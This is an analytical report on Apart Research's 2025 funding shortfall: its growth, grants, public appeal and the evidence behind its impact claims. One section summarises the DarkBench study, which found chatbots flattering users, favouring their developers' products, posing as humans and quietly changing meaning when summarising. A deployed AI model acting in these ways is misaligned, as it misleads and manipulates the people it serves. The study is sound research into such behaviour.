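# Apart Research's 2025 funding shortfall and public appeal

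## How Apart Research grew and who paid for it, 2022 to early 2025

Apart Research is a small non-profit that runs weekend research hackathons and a part-time research fellowship in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Esben Kran co-founded it in 2022 and led it through its first years, later with Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier. Apart is remote-first, so people can take part from anywhere and keep their jobs. In May 2025 the organisation announced that it had raised about $680,000 in the previous twelve months, would run out of money in June, and needed $954,800 to operate for another year.

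Organisations like Apart make up what people in the field call a talent pipeline, a series of programmes that finds people with useful skills, trains them and helps them into AI safety work. Apart's fellows do not pay for this help, and most of its funding came from a few grantmakers. Who they were and what they funded partly explain how Apart doubled its fellowship during 2024 but was nearly out of money by the middle of 2025.

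### From a weekend to a paper

Philip Quirke started with little knowledge of AI, and the first step was a hackathon. In a testimonial that Apart Research included in a funding request from about December 2023, Quirke remembered it as a tough weekend with a little progress and some positive feedback.

Apart calls these events Sprints. Anyone can enter, online or at a local site. Over two or three days, teams hear talks, get help from mentors and run a pilot experiment on the Sprint's topic. A jury of established researchers reviews what they submit. Selection happens only at this point and is based on the reviews, not CVs.

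In March 2024 Apart held a Sprint, or hackathon, with METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Apart Research (2024) reported in a later funding request that the 168 participants produced 230 ideas for new tests, 108 written specifications and 28 working implementations. Only ten of them became fellows. Six months later, those ten were finishing five research projects, two of which had been accepted to workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

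Apart now has a step called the Studio between the hackathon and the fellowship. Its requests of 2023 and 2024 do not mention the Studio, and promising teams at that time went straight from the hackathon to the fellowship. By May 2025, the Studio was a four-week programme in which teams turned the best Sprint ideas into research proposals, according to an early copy of the appeal (Apart Research, 2025).

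The Lab Fellowship comes last and runs part-time and remotely for three to six months. Teams work through four stages, with weekly meetings and a review of their work at each stage. Apart provides project management, advisers and computing power. The goal is a peer-reviewed paper with the fellows as lead authors.

Quirke went through this fellowship and said that any job in AI safety would be thanks to it. FAR AI, a research non-profit, later hired Quirke as a project manager. Apart and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that makes grants for reducing catastrophic risks, both put money into this career change. In LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list a grant of $61,000 to Quirke personally for six months of study.

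In a late 2024 funding request, Apart Research put the direct cost of a fellow at about $3,303 and the cost of a hackathon participant at as little as $30. It said the cost per fellow could fall close to zero if fellows won their own research grants. That would reduce Apart's spending, but somebody would still pay for the fellows' time. At $3,303 each, 35 fellows would cost about $116,000, a small part of the $452,000 Apart requested for four months. Staff accounted for $284,000 of that request.

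### Two staff, then four, then eight

The hackathons began in November 2022 under the name Alignment Jams. For much of 2023 Apart had the equivalent of two full-time staff. A reviewer on Manifund, a website where projects post funding requests and donors publicly pledge money, wondered why nobody else had funded the organisation yet. Apart replied that a team of two had been busy improving the programmes and had no capacity for fundraising. By then, a new member of the leadership and two half-time assistants had brought the staff to the equivalent of four full-time.

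The figures in Apart's own requests show what happened next.

| | Mid-2023 | About December 2023 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff (full-time equivalent) | about 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Hackathon participants since November 2022 | over 900 | 1,248 | over 2,100 |
| Projects submitted | 168 | 209 | over 350 |
| Money requested | $50,000 for one post and five hackathons | $164,000 to continue for six months, or $248,000 to grow | $452,000 for four months |

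The fellowship grew fastest. Apart had 24 fellows in all of 2023. In the first quarter of 2024 it had 17 at once, working on seven projects, and by the third quarter it had 35 working on eleven projects. Apart planned for more than 200 fellows in 2025.

Costs rose faster than any of this. Apart's December 2023 request works out to $27,000 a month to keep going and $41,000 to expand. A year later the figure was $113,000 a month, including a reserve of about a tenth. Conference travel, office space, computing and a doubling of staff explain part of the rise. Each month, Apart now needed more than twice the total it had requested in mid-2023 for a post and five hackathons.

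### Grants with strings and grants without

Much of Apart's early money came as restricted grants, which pay only for a named project. Open Philanthropy, a large AI safety funder now called Coefficient Giving, was among the first to give one. In December 2022 it recommended two grants totaling $130,050 for four hackathons. Sponsors such as Apollo Research, which tests AI models, and the Cooperative AI Foundation later paid between $1,000 and $20,000 for particular events or pieces of work.

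Apart's first Manifund request, *Six-month support for a Program Manager* (2023), was of the same kind. Its $50,000 budget consisted of $35,000 for the manager, $10,000 for prizes and $5,000 for everything else. Renan Araujo, a regrantor (someone to whom Manifund gives a budget to grant on their own judgement), gave $5,000. Araujo had run one of Apart's hackathons for about 30 people that April, as part of a talent search among Brazilian students. Apart had found the questions, speakers and mentors, which would have been too much work for the local team. Araujo was less sure about the quality of the research, and wondered whether the emphasis on publishing it was a mistake.

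Kran later reported that Apart had run more hackathons with partner institutions and was using the Manifund money for those the partners had not fully funded. The update did not mention a programme manager. A restricted grant that is only partly funded can cover events without covering new staff to run them.

General support is money that an organisation can spend on anything, including salaries. Apart asked for it openly in December 2023, to "sustain and grow Apart as a whole". The same reviewer who had asked about other funders also asked whether donors would do better to fund individuals directly. Apart replied that it met so many people at its Sprints that it could spot talent other funders would overlook. Quirke's case fits both views, since LTFF funded Quirke directly, but after Apart had provided training and Quirke had work to show.

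Apart did receive some general funding. Early in 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander awarded Kran $59,000 for Apart through ACX Grants, a small grants programme attached to his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) names no particular project for the money. A second grant was unlikely, since Alexander had wanted to avoid AI alignment in that round and promised to stick to that rule afterwards. In 2025 he asked past grantees for news and got none from Apart, but wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* that it seemed to need money urgently.

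In late 2024 Apart reported raising more than $500,000 in twelve months from sources including LTFF, ACX Grants and the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on emerging technologies. It did not say how much each had given. Excluding the ACX money, more than $440,000 came from LTFF (which later turned Apart down), Foresight and any unnamed funders. Foresight's share may have been restricted in practice, because when Foresight announced its AI safety grants, it limited them to three areas (neurotechnology, computer security, and interactions among many AI systems). It expected to spend $1 million to $1.2 million a year across all three.

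In late 2024, Apart Research wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many donors to this field read, that it was raising a round to run the lab through 2025 and 2026. It named no target, but at the monthly rate in its Manifund request, two years would have cost around $2.7 million. It offered forum readers much smaller things to fund: a better website for $7,000 to $25,000, $20,000 to send more fellows to conferences, and similar sums for outreach and for extending existing research. All of these were additions to an organisation that would already be running, so a reader could easily have concluded that the core was safe. The Manifund request, which called Apart "a safe bet", gave no reason to think otherwise.

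### Where the $680,000 came from

The early copy of the May 2025 appeal lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) and Open Philanthropy as Apart's funders over the previous twelve months. It lists LTFF, Foresight and ACX Grants only as earlier supporters. The copy gives no amounts, but the funders' own records include one amount.

In the second half of 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) ran a grant round with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Twelve recommenders estimated how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, then debated and revised their estimates, and Tallinn decided how far to rely on each recommender. The *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $294,000 for "General support of Apart Research". A figure of $20,000 in brackets appears to be the part that SFF had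 already advanced as a speculation grant, a smaller payment made before the round ends. The total was respectable, though FAR AI got $383,000 in the same round and MATS, a better-known training programme for AI safety researchers, got $639,000.

Apart has no charitable status of its own, so it received its money through Ashgro Inc., a registered charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor. Ashgro takes in donations, handles the accounts and provides legal support. These services account for $47,600 of the $954,800 budget in the appeal, or about 5 percent. Fiscal sponsorship is common among small AI safety groups, and several others in the SFF round also received their grants through Ashgro.

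SFF's $294,000 is 43 percent of the $680,000 total. If Apart's list is complete, the other $386,000 or so must have come from AISTOF and Open Philanthropy. AISTOF pools money from several donors. It started in September 2023 and is managed by JueYan Zhang, according to Zhang's staff profile at Schmidt Sciences. On Manifund, AISTOF reports that it has raised more than $30 million and committed more than 150 grants, but it gives no figure for Apart. Open Philanthropy's page on Apart covers the hackathon grants of 2022, which are too old to count toward the total. The public record therefore does not show how the two funders split the $386,000, when they gave it or what it was for. The purpose would be the most useful to know, because restricted money could not have kept the whole staff on.

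Apart had six funders in a year and a half, but the people behind them overlapped. Zhang, who runs AISTOF, also makes speculation grants for SFF. Alexander, of ACX Grants, was one of six recommenders on the SFF track that awarded all of Apart's $294,000. Anton Makiievskyi supported the 2023 Manifund request and also donated to ACX Grants. There is nothing improper in this, and SFF's announcement does not show how any one recommender rated Apart. But in a group this small, a good or bad opinion of an organisation can probably spread quickly.

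The two lists of funders also have no name in common, although the periods they cover, roughly November 2023 to November 2024 and May 2024 to May 2025, overlap by half a year. If both lists are close to complete, the three funders on the first list gave before the summer of 2024 and those on the second gave mostly after the autumn, with little in between. SFF and Open Philanthropy had supported Apart before, in 2023 and 2022 respectively, so old funders did sometimes return, but too irregularly for Apart to plan its payroll around them.

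The $680,000 averages about $57,000 a month over the year in which Apart raised it. The late-2024 budget was twice that, and even the smaller budget in the May 2025 appeal was about $80,000 a month. These budgets show planned spending, and Apart may well have spent less. At the rate in the late-2024 budget, the whole SFF grant would have paid for about eleven weeks of operations.

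## The appeal of May 2025 and Kran's explanation of the shortfall

By 25 May 2025 Apart Research had posted an appeal for general support on Manifund from its own account, titled *Keep Apart Research Going*. The closing date was 30 June, about when Apart expected to run out of money. Apart wrote that without new funding it would have to disband a team it had spent two and a half years building.

### What the money would keep running

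Most of the $954,800 was for eight full-time staff, who would manage the fellows' research, provide engineering help and run the Sprints. They would cost $691,200 for the year, an average of $86,400 each. Another $156,000 was for the programmes, with $54,000 for research software, infrastructure for the Studio and the Lab Fellowship, and fellows' conference costs, and $102,000 for travel, meals and accommodation for staff and for fellows presenting their work. The remaining $107,600 would cover Ashgro's charges as fiscal sponsor and $60,000 of office rent, software subscriptions and similar costs.

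With this money, Apart hoped to have more than 200 Sprint participants a month, at least 30 fellows at a time and 10 to 15 new peer-reviewed papers. Its late 2024 plan was larger, with more than 200 fellows expected in 2025. Thirty fellows at a time, each staying three to six months, would be 60 to 120 a year. The monthly budget had also fallen, from $113,000 to about $79,600. Apart still counted eight staff, but it put their monthly cost at $57,600 instead of $71,000, and it dropped the reserve from the earlier request.

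Even so, the new budget was 40 percent more than the $680,000 Apart had raised in the previous year. Raising the same amount again would have covered eight and a half months and left a gap of about $275,000. Apart therefore had to keep all its existing funding sources and find another that would provide nearly as much as SFF.

Apart named four sums and described what each would achieve.

| Sum | Time it would last at the full budget | What Apart expected to keep running |
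|---|---|---|
| $120,000 | about six and a half weeks | Its "position in AI safety" and work on automated tools, with cuts to staff and all programmes |
| $238,700 | 3 months | Research and events |
| $477,400 | 6 months | Research and events until the end of 2025 |
| $954,800 | 12 months | Research and events into 2026 |

The three larger sums are a quarter, a half and the whole of the same budget, so each step up would fund Apart for longer. The purpose of the $120,000 option is less clear. It would pay one person for a year and leave about $34,000 for everything else, yet Apart wrote that it would expand its tools for research and for bringing people into the field. Without Sprints or fellows, it would have little means of bringing people in. Apart did not say how long the money would last or which staff would stay.

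Apart listed what smaller donations would fund: $200 for three hackathon participants, $5,000 for a fellow, $50,000 for three Sprints and $100,000 for four published papers. The first figure works out to about $67 a participant, whereas Apart had quoted as little as $30 half a year earlier. The price of a fellow had risen from $3,303 to $5,000, which now included conference attendance. Apart did not explain whether these prices included a share of staff salaries. Either way, $200 would bring three people into a Sprint only if someone else had already paid the staff to run it.

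Manifund collects donors' pledges only once a project has reached its minimum, signed a grant agreement and received Manifund's approval. Otherwise the donors get their money back. Apart set its minimum at $10,000. An early copy of the page shows ten pledges of $10 to $60, totaling $346.

Pledging of this kind protects people from paying for a project that never starts. It offered less protection here, because the $10,000 minimum would have run Apart for less than four days. Manifund could have paid out the pledges once they passed that minimum, leaving Apart $110,000 short of its smallest target. A minimum of $238,700 would have assured donors that their money would keep the programmes open for a while. But Apart would then have received nothing through Manifund if it raised $200,000, which was probably too great a risk for an organisation about to miss its payroll.

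### A donor asks what happened

On 28 May an Effective Altruism Forum member who writes as Eevee posted the question "Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?" Eevee had taken part in one of the hackathons, had given Apart about $300 the previous December and thought it would be a shame if it closed. But the appeal had not explained how Apart got into this position. Eevee asked whether big funders had abruptly stopped paying, why there was no cash reserve, and whether Apart had hired eight people too quickly, before it had the savings to keep them. Eevee also wondered why the Manifund minimum was so high when pledges were coming in so slowly.

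Kran replied at length. The appeal listed him only as a co-founder and adviser, and listed nobody as chief executive. Apart Research later explained on Manifund that he had become chairman of the board and interim chief executive, mainly to find a replacement, while building Seldon, a for-profit sister organisation. So the fullest explanation of the shortfall comes from the person who had led Apart while it grew. He was in a position to know what had happened, but he also had reasons to describe it favourably.

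### The grant that LTFF refused

Kran wrote that Apart had applied to LTFF for another grant and had been confident of getting it because it had done better than expected with the last one. LTFF turned it down. By his account, the person evaluating Apart's application rated it second among all the applications they were handling, and LTFF refused it only because it was too large for the fund, which was shorter of money than Apart had realised.

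Five months before the appeal, LTFF had given some warning to anyone building a 2025 budget around its grants. In *Announcing the Q1 2025 Long-Term Future Fund grant round*, published in December 2024, Linch, calebp and Habryka (2024) told applicants that many more projects were now worth funding, while the money for many of them had become scarcer and less flexible. They planned to use the coming round to reset the fund's bar for making a grant. However, they were describing the field as a whole and gave no figure for LTFF's own balance. A fund can raise its bar because competing projects have improved as well as because it has less to spend.

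Another obstacle that winter, which Kran did not mention, was a limit on how long grants could run. According to a reader who commented under the announcement, the application page ruled out any grant that ran past 31 August 2025. That would have given an organisation like Apart a few months of money at most. On 11 February, four days before applications closed, calebp replied that LTFF had just lifted the limit, but did not explain why it had existed. The limit may have had nothing to do with a lack of funds, but it suggests that early 2025 was an awkward time to ask LTFF for a year of salaries.

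The claim about size is easier to believe. LTFF made more than 820 grants between 2017 and its closure in 2026, worth just under $35 million, or less than $43,000 each on average, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, an announcement by the organisation that housed it. Kran did not reveal how much Apart had requested, but half a year of its new budget would have cost as much as eleven average LTFF grants. A fund manager who liked Apart would have had to choose it over perhaps ten researchers who needed stipends, and paying such researchers was one of the fund's main purposes.

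*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* reports that LTFF had about $3.7 million left when its managers decided to close it in August 2026. Their reasons were that other work seemed more valuable to them and that they were tired of the legal difficulties that came with unusual grants, not that they lacked money. By then other funders had moved into the field and more were preparing to, so LTFF's healthy balance in the summer of 2026 is poor evidence about the spring of 2025.

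Kran is the only source for the second-place rating, which could mean a great deal or very little, depending on how many applications the evaluator had and how good they were. If Kran is right about the rating, LTFF refused mostly because its own funds were limited. That matters to a donor deciding whether to step in, because a project that an informed funder wanted but could not afford is a much better prospect than one it had doubts about.

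### Open Philanthropy's smaller grants

Open Philanthropy cannot have refused Apart because it lacked money, at least not in the way LTFF may have. One commenter on the forum raised the unconfirmed possibility that it had pulled its support and prompted other funders to withdraw theirs, as the commenter believed had happened to the Center for AI Policy, a group in Washington. Someone else disputed that account of the Center and knew nothing either way about Apart. Kran replied that Open Philanthropy had not pulled any funding. He said it had made a few fairly small grants, which he called pivotal and was grateful for, but that it had always supplied a minority of Apart's money and had not supported its growth, and he found it hard to tell why.

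The grant data support Kran's main point. Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, which reproduces the funder's description, records a $161,280 grant from Open Philanthropy in January 2025, four months before the appeal. That is 24 percent of the $680,000. If Apart named all its funders, about $225,000 must have come from AISTOF.

But the grant was for monthly hackathons. If it covered a year of them, it provided about $13,400 for each, compared with the roughly $32,500 Open Philanthropy paid for each of four hackathons in 2022. The grant would have helped with the first step of Apart's pipeline but done little for the fellowship. Kran said staff spent most of their working hours on the fellowship and the research accelerator that leads into it.

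Kran's explanation relies heavily on the difference between funding for particular research projects and funding for a global programme that finds and trains people. He wrote that Apart got enough restricted money for research projects because many foundations and companies offer it. For the programme, he saw three main funders: Open Philanthropy, LTFF and SFF. In the year before the appeal, SFF gave Apart general support, Open Philanthropy paid for hackathons and LTFF refused to fund it.

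Apart Research told donors in the appeal that it had "already diversified our funding drastically", and presented this as protection against a shortage. Kran's examples of this diversification include sponsors of research events, paid research collaborations and $5,000 of computing for each team from the cloud company Lambda Labs. These are useful, but Apart cannot pay a project manager with computing credits. Kran also lists many large research grants. Apart named only three funders for the $680,000, so either those grants were older or the total leaves them out. If it leaves them out, Apart's income for the year was higher than the appeal suggests, though Apart could not have spent the extra on the whole organisation.

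Kran thought Open Philanthropy did not give more because its reviews of Apart had not gone very deep and its staff had engaged little with the organisation. He wrote that Apart often had good answers to funders' doubts but learned of those doubts only after the decision. He also wrote that grantmakers had been quite excited whenever he had managed a longer conversation with them. That may be true, but grantmakers who are already interested are also more likely to agree to a longer conversation.

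He also believed that Apart's reputation was out of date. People took it for an undergraduate programme that only ran hackathons and worked mainly on mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. He wrote that most Sprint participants were graduate students or people further into their careers, and by his rough estimate 30 to 40 percent of all participants were mid-career technical people. Apart's early papers had followed the interests of a former research director, but it had since moved on to subjects such as the science of testing AI models and manipulative design. Kran thought that focusing on a single popular research topic would have made fundraising easier but defeated Apart's purpose of exploring neglected ones.

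Open Philanthropy may have funded only hackathons because its staff shared the old view of Apart. They may also have known the fellowship well and not been convinced by it, or Apart may have asked them to fund only hackathons. Neither Open Philanthropy nor LTFF gave its side in the forum thread, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

Kran argued that people in AI safety give too much weight to a funder's refusal. Investors turned down Airbnb and Amazon early on, and funders repeatedly rejected Katalin Karikó, whose research later led to mRNA vaccines. AI safety had relied from early on one very rich donor, Dustin Moskovitz, whose money Open Philanthropy distributes, and Kran thought this had made people too willing to let a project close when Open Philanthropy declined to fund it. Charities in other fields spend years courting wealthy donors and employ whole teams to do it.

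The last part of this is a fair criticism. The examples are weaker, since Kran could choose them only because they succeeded, and nobody keeps a list of the companies that investors were right to avoid. He conceded that people can sometimes learn more from a refusal by Open Philanthropy than from one by a government science agency. Apart's two refusals, or partial refusals, also have different implications. LTFF apparently wanted to help but lacked the money, while Open Philanthropy could have funded more but chose, for whatever reason, to support only one part of the work.

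### Growth, reserves and Kran's list of mistakes

In reply to Eevee's question about growth, Kran wrote that Apart had planned its size on the assumption that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2023 and again to 2024, but in 2025 it did not. He said it might have been wiser to stay at the mid-2024 scale for longer, although the speed of AI development was a reason to grow. He added that Apart had not grown by more than 50 percent over the previous year's budget.

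That last figure is difficult to match with Apart's own requests. Between December 2023 and late 2024, its staff doubled and the amount it sought each month nearly tripled, even compared with the version of the 2023 request that allowed for growth. Kran may have been comparing Apart's actual spending, which it has not published, or comparing 2024 with the reduced budget in the appeal. The appeal was 40 percent above the previous year's income, which would fit. But Apart made that plan after the trouble had started, so it is a poor measure of how quickly Apart had been growing until then.

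Apart's reported twelve-month income rose from more than $500,000 in late 2024 to $680,000 in May 2025. These totals don't show when each grant arrived, but they show no sign of a sudden loss of funders. Apart had committed to costs that required its income to rise further, and it did not receive the grant it was counting on for that increase.

Kran did not fully answer the question about reserves. He replied that other AI safety organisations also depended on a few funders and faced similar funding cliffs, and that the public campaign was part of Apart's contingency plan. The first point is plausible, though he named no examples. The second relies on a public appeal in place of savings. The reserve in Apart's late-2024 request would have covered roughly twelve days of operations. The appeal included no reserve, so even if donors had met the full goal, Apart would have been back in the same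 position by the summer of 2026 unless it had found new grants.

He was more forthcoming about what Apart should have done differently. He said it should have kept track of its funders' own finances and not assumed that good results on one grant would lead to another. It should have relied less on its expectation that funding for AI safety would grow as AI became more capable and the problem more urgent. It should have spent more time in San Francisco and London, where it could have met funders and answered their doubts in person. It had told too few people about its work beyond its own participants, partners and academic contacts. It had also put too few personal stories in its applications and was surprised by how much they mattered to funders, so it included many in the campaign.

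Kran concluded that Apart had acted as well as it could, but his list suggests otherwise. LTFF's warning about scarcer money was public in December 2024, and after two lean years Apart did not need hindsight to know that a grant is uncertain until it arrives. Other items on the list would have been slow to help. Kran guessed that better communication would take about six months to bring results, and that donors from outside AI safety usually take two years to win over, so their support would have come in 2026 at the earliest.

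Kran attributed the lateness of the appeal mainly to funders who were slow to reply, which he described as normal in this field. Linch and colleagues at LTFF had promised to reply by the end of March to everyone who applied by 15 February. If Apart applied in that round and LTFF kept its promise, Apart knew about the refusal eight weeks before the appeal went live. Kran acknowledged that the campaign could have started earlier but called this a minor point. The campaign had five weeks between its launch and closing date, so another eight would have made a considerable difference. However, Kran did not say when LTFF made its decision or which funders had kept Apart waiting, so the funders may still have caused the delay.

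## What the impact report claimed and how far the evidence goes

Donors had five weeks to decide whether Apart Research was worth saving. To help them, Apart published an impact report alongside the appeal and gave the report's main totals on Manifund. Apart posted an update on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025.

| Apart's totals since it began | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
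| Sprints | 42 | 45 |
| Sprint participants | over 3,500 | over 5,000 |
| People in the Studio since December 2024 | 40 | 45 |
| Lab fellows | 105 | 105 |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 22 | 22 |
| Placements | 26, at more than 20 organisations | 30, at more than 20 organisations |

Apart Research did not explain in the appeal how it had counted any of these. A fellow could be anyone who started the Lab Fellowship or only someone who finished it. The term "participant" is even vaguer. At one of Apart's later Sprints, 33 people came to the Bogotá site on the first day and 25 of them submitted a report, according to the organiser's account, *Running the Bogota hub of Apart's Global South AI Safety*. Apart could reasonably have counted either group as participants, or everyone who had signed up.

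The choice probably affects the totals a lot. Until late 2024, Apart reported about six participants per project submitted. Over the following year it added about 2,900 participants but only 135 projects, or 21 participants per project. More than 1,000 of them were in a Sprint that was still under way when Apart posted the update, so their projects may be missing. Excluding those participants, the ratio is still about 14 to one. Either far fewer people were finishing a project, or Apart had started to count participants more loosely.

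The totals for fellows and papers did not change in six months, although Apart announced in the same update that NeurIPS had accepted a new paper for its main conference. Apart also wrote that it had run five hackathons since June, but its hackathon total rose by only three. These errors understate Apart's output, so they don't suggest exaggeration, but they do suggest that nobody was keeping a single up-to-date record.

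### DarkBench and the other papers

Apart's claim about its papers is the easiest to check, because conferences publish lists of what they accept. Its total of 22 does not distinguish main-conference papers from workshop papers, which are usually easier to get accepted. Apart also said that two papers were chosen for talks, known as orals, at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Apart did not name them in the appeal, but *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) appears as an oral in ICLR's public listing.

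DarkBench tests how often chatbots use dark patterns, design tricks that steer people into doing something they did not intend. Kran and colleagues chose six: favouring the developer's own products, befriending users to keep them using the chatbot, flattering their existing opinions, posing as a person, producing harmful material, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it, which they call "sneaking". They wrote sample prompts meant to provoke each behaviour, had language models generate more, and reviewed the results. They gave the final 660 prompts to 14 models. Three of these, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also judged every answer, including their own.

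On average, the judges found the dark pattern in 48 percent of the answers. Sneaking was the most common, at 79 percent, and flattery the least common, at 13 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest overall rate, 30 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, 61 percent.

The prompts were meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the 48 percent figure does not estimate how often people meet it in ordinary use. The team also could not test the hidden instructions that companies add to their chatbots, and found that the Gemini judge scored Google's models more leniently on product favouritism. Their claim that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products goes too far, because a model's answers can show favouritism but not whether anyone intended it.

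DarkBench is good evidence that a Sprint can lead to serious research. The work began at Apart's Sprints, Apart paid for the computing, and LTFF helped fund the work. It is weaker evidence about the fellowship, because newcomers are supposed to lead there and Kran, who ran Apart, is listed first among five authors who contributed equally.

In 2026 *DarkBench+*, by Liu, Jing and colleagues, expanded DarkBench to ten categories and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Most of the team work at China People's Police University and none work at Apart. They tested nearly 40 newer models and found dark patterns in about 28 percent of answers in Chinese and 29 percent in English. Those rates are well below the earlier 48 percent, but the prompts and categories were different and the team left out refusals, so the drop does not prove that chatbots have improved. The paper does show that researchers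 outside Apart found the method worth extending.

A citation alone is much weaker evidence for a donor. *Pingquanqi (Equalizer)* (2026), a proposal for governing how people interact with AI agents, calls DarkBench the strongest empirical baseline, but of the six patterns it says DarkBench measures, only sycophancy (flattery) is on DarkBench's list. On behalf of Apart Research, Kran posted a list of more than 50 institutions outside universities that had cited its work. The list includes Meta three times under different names, Alibaba twice, the games company Ubisoft and the Space Telescope Science Institute. It shows that Apart's papers circulate widely, though few of these institutions may have relied on them.

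Press coverage included an interview with Kran in VentureBeat's *Darkness rising*. Apart also wrote that DarkBench led the EU AI Office to invite Kran to help with tests for manipulation, and that another team took its critique of Meta's cybersecurity tests to Meta's staff. If true, these are better signs of influence than a citation count, but Apart is the only source for both.

### What a paper costs

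Apart offered four papers for $100,000, or $25,000 each. If its whole $954,800 budget were divided among the 10 to 15 papers it planned, each would cost between $64,000 and $95,000.

Both figures can be right. The marginal cost of a paper is what Apart would spend to produce one more when other donors have already covered its staff, software and office. The full cost includes a share of those expenses. Dividing the whole budget by the number of papers gives an even higher figure, because the budget also pays for Sprints and for training people who may never publish.

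Apart did not explain how it arrived at $25,000 per paper. It priced a fellow at $5,000, and 105 fellows and 22 papers works out to nearly five fellows per paper, so the figure may just be the cost of five fellows. In that case, sponsoring a fellow and funding a fifth of a paper would have paid for the same thing.

The November update was clearer, explaining that Apart's prices were averages from recent groups and included support from its core team, and that adding one more person to an existing group would cost much less. If the May prices worked the same way, they should add up to roughly the budget. The 60 to 120 fellows Apart planned for would cost $300,000 to $600,000 a year. Monthly Sprints would add $200,000, and the Studio perhaps $80,000 at the November price of $1,000 a person. The total is between 61 and 92 percent of the budget.

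The lower figure is more realistic because, at nearly five fellows a paper, 60 fellows would produce about 12 papers, while 120 would produce about 25, far more than Apart planned. So if donors had paid the listed prices for everything Apart planned, it would probably still have been several hundred thousand dollars short.

Which cost to use depends on what else a donor expects to happen. Once Apart's payroll was covered, the marginal cost would be the right figure for judging a further gift. In May 2025 the payroll was not covered, so anyone deciding whether to rescue Apart needed to compare its whole budget with everything that budget would fund.

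### One hackathon participant's move to METR

Training was a large part of that, and Apart's main example was Sami Jawhar, an entrepreneur with a background in physics and robotics. Jawhar took part in the March 2024 Sprint with METR and later joined METR's technical staff, which Apart said was "largely because of our event". He also worked on DarkBench, and the published paper lists METR as his affiliation, which confirms that he worked there but not why he got the job.

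The story is plausible because METR helped to run the event. Apart later said the partnership let METR get hundreds of test tasks written while it looked for people to hire. But someone willing to spend a weekend writing tests for METR might have applied there anyway. It would help to know whether Jawhar had already contacted METR or similar organisations, when METR first considered hiring him, and whether his work at the Sprint changed its mind. METR could also say whom it would have hired otherwise. If the next candidate was just as good, Apart changed Jawhar's career without adding much to METR's work.

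Apart's other cases rest mostly on what the participants believe. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Lab Fellowship had saved 1.5 to 2 years. Zainab Ali Majid, who founded the company Asymmetric Security after working in digital forensics, traced all their work in AI security back to Apart. People know a lot about their own careers, so these accounts deserve some weight. But nobody can observe the careers they would otherwise have had, and Apart chose these cases from a spreadsheet of its best ones.

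### Why 26 out of 105 is not a success rate

Apart did not say that all 26 placements went to fellows, and it credits Jawhar's move to a Sprint, so the figure does not show that a quarter of the 105 fellows found jobs. If the placements could come from anyone who had attended a Sprint, the rate would be 26 out of 3,500, or 0.7 percent. Some fellows may also have been too new to have looked for work.

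It is also unclear what counts as a placement. In his forum reply, Kran listed jobs separately from places on other training programmes such as MATS, but the appeal gives only one total. Including training places could make that total much larger. Someone who looked through the profiles of 52 Apart fellows found that nine had gone on to another fellowship and six had done one before. Kran's list of employers also does not show how many of the jobs were in AI safety.

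But Apart may have missed some successes. It admitted in November that it had collected little information about people at its local sites, and that organisers in Paris and at Georgia Tech had reported several career changes. So the true share of fellows who moved into the field could be above or below a quarter.

AI Safety Camp, an older programme in which teams work with a research mentor, shows how much estimates of a programme's impact depend on the method. Its organisers paid for an outside assessment, in which Holton and Yagudin traced 101 former participants. Twenty-one had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. After excluding those with earlier research experience in related fields, the assessors counted eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed. In a separate survey, 4 of 24 respondents called the camp pivotal. That is 17 percent of respondents,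 but only 1.6 percent of all participants if the camp was pivotal for no one else.

Holton and Yagudin settled on 5 to 10 percent, at a likely cost of $12,000 to $30,000 for each new researcher. Yagudin had attended the camp, so they were not fully independent, and they acknowledged that it draws people already interested in AI safety. Still, readers can see how they got from 21 people to eight and can dispute individual steps. Apart had only 105 fellows to trace and could have done the same in a few weeks.

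### Looking for a comparison group

Even a careful count of this kind depends on someone's judgement about what people would have done without the programme. In 2026 an evaluation specialist with no stake in the field audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, including Apart, and posted the results on the Effective Altruism Forum. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Two had published the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one a full cost per outcome. The programmes that discussed their counterfactual impact relied on asking participants.

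The auditor proposed a method called regression discontinuity. When a programme scores its applicants and admits the top 30, the 30th and 31st applicants are probably about equally able and keen, and small errors in scoring could easily have reversed them. If those just above the cutoff are much more likely to work in AI safety 18 months later than those just below it, the programme probably made the difference. Programmes already have the scores, and many of the outcomes are on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, though using old applications for research would raise privacy questions. Since most programmes admit only a few dozen people at a time, several would have to pool their data.

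This would not work for Apart's Sprints, because Apart turns nobody away. It could compare participants with people who signed up and never came, but those people were probably less interested. A lottery for places at a crowded local site would allow a fairer comparison, but people who lost could still take part online.

The Studio is more promising, since Apart selects people for it based on reviews and could follow the teams that narrowly missed a place. But teammates share a score, so 45 people in the Studio amount to perhaps a dozen separate cases, and juries for different Sprints may not mark to the same standard. The Sprint that included Bogotá offers one way around the differing standards, because it had three slots for Latin American teams, two for the Asia-Pacific region and one for Africa. A team that just missed out in one region may have been as good as a winner from another region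 in the same Sprint.

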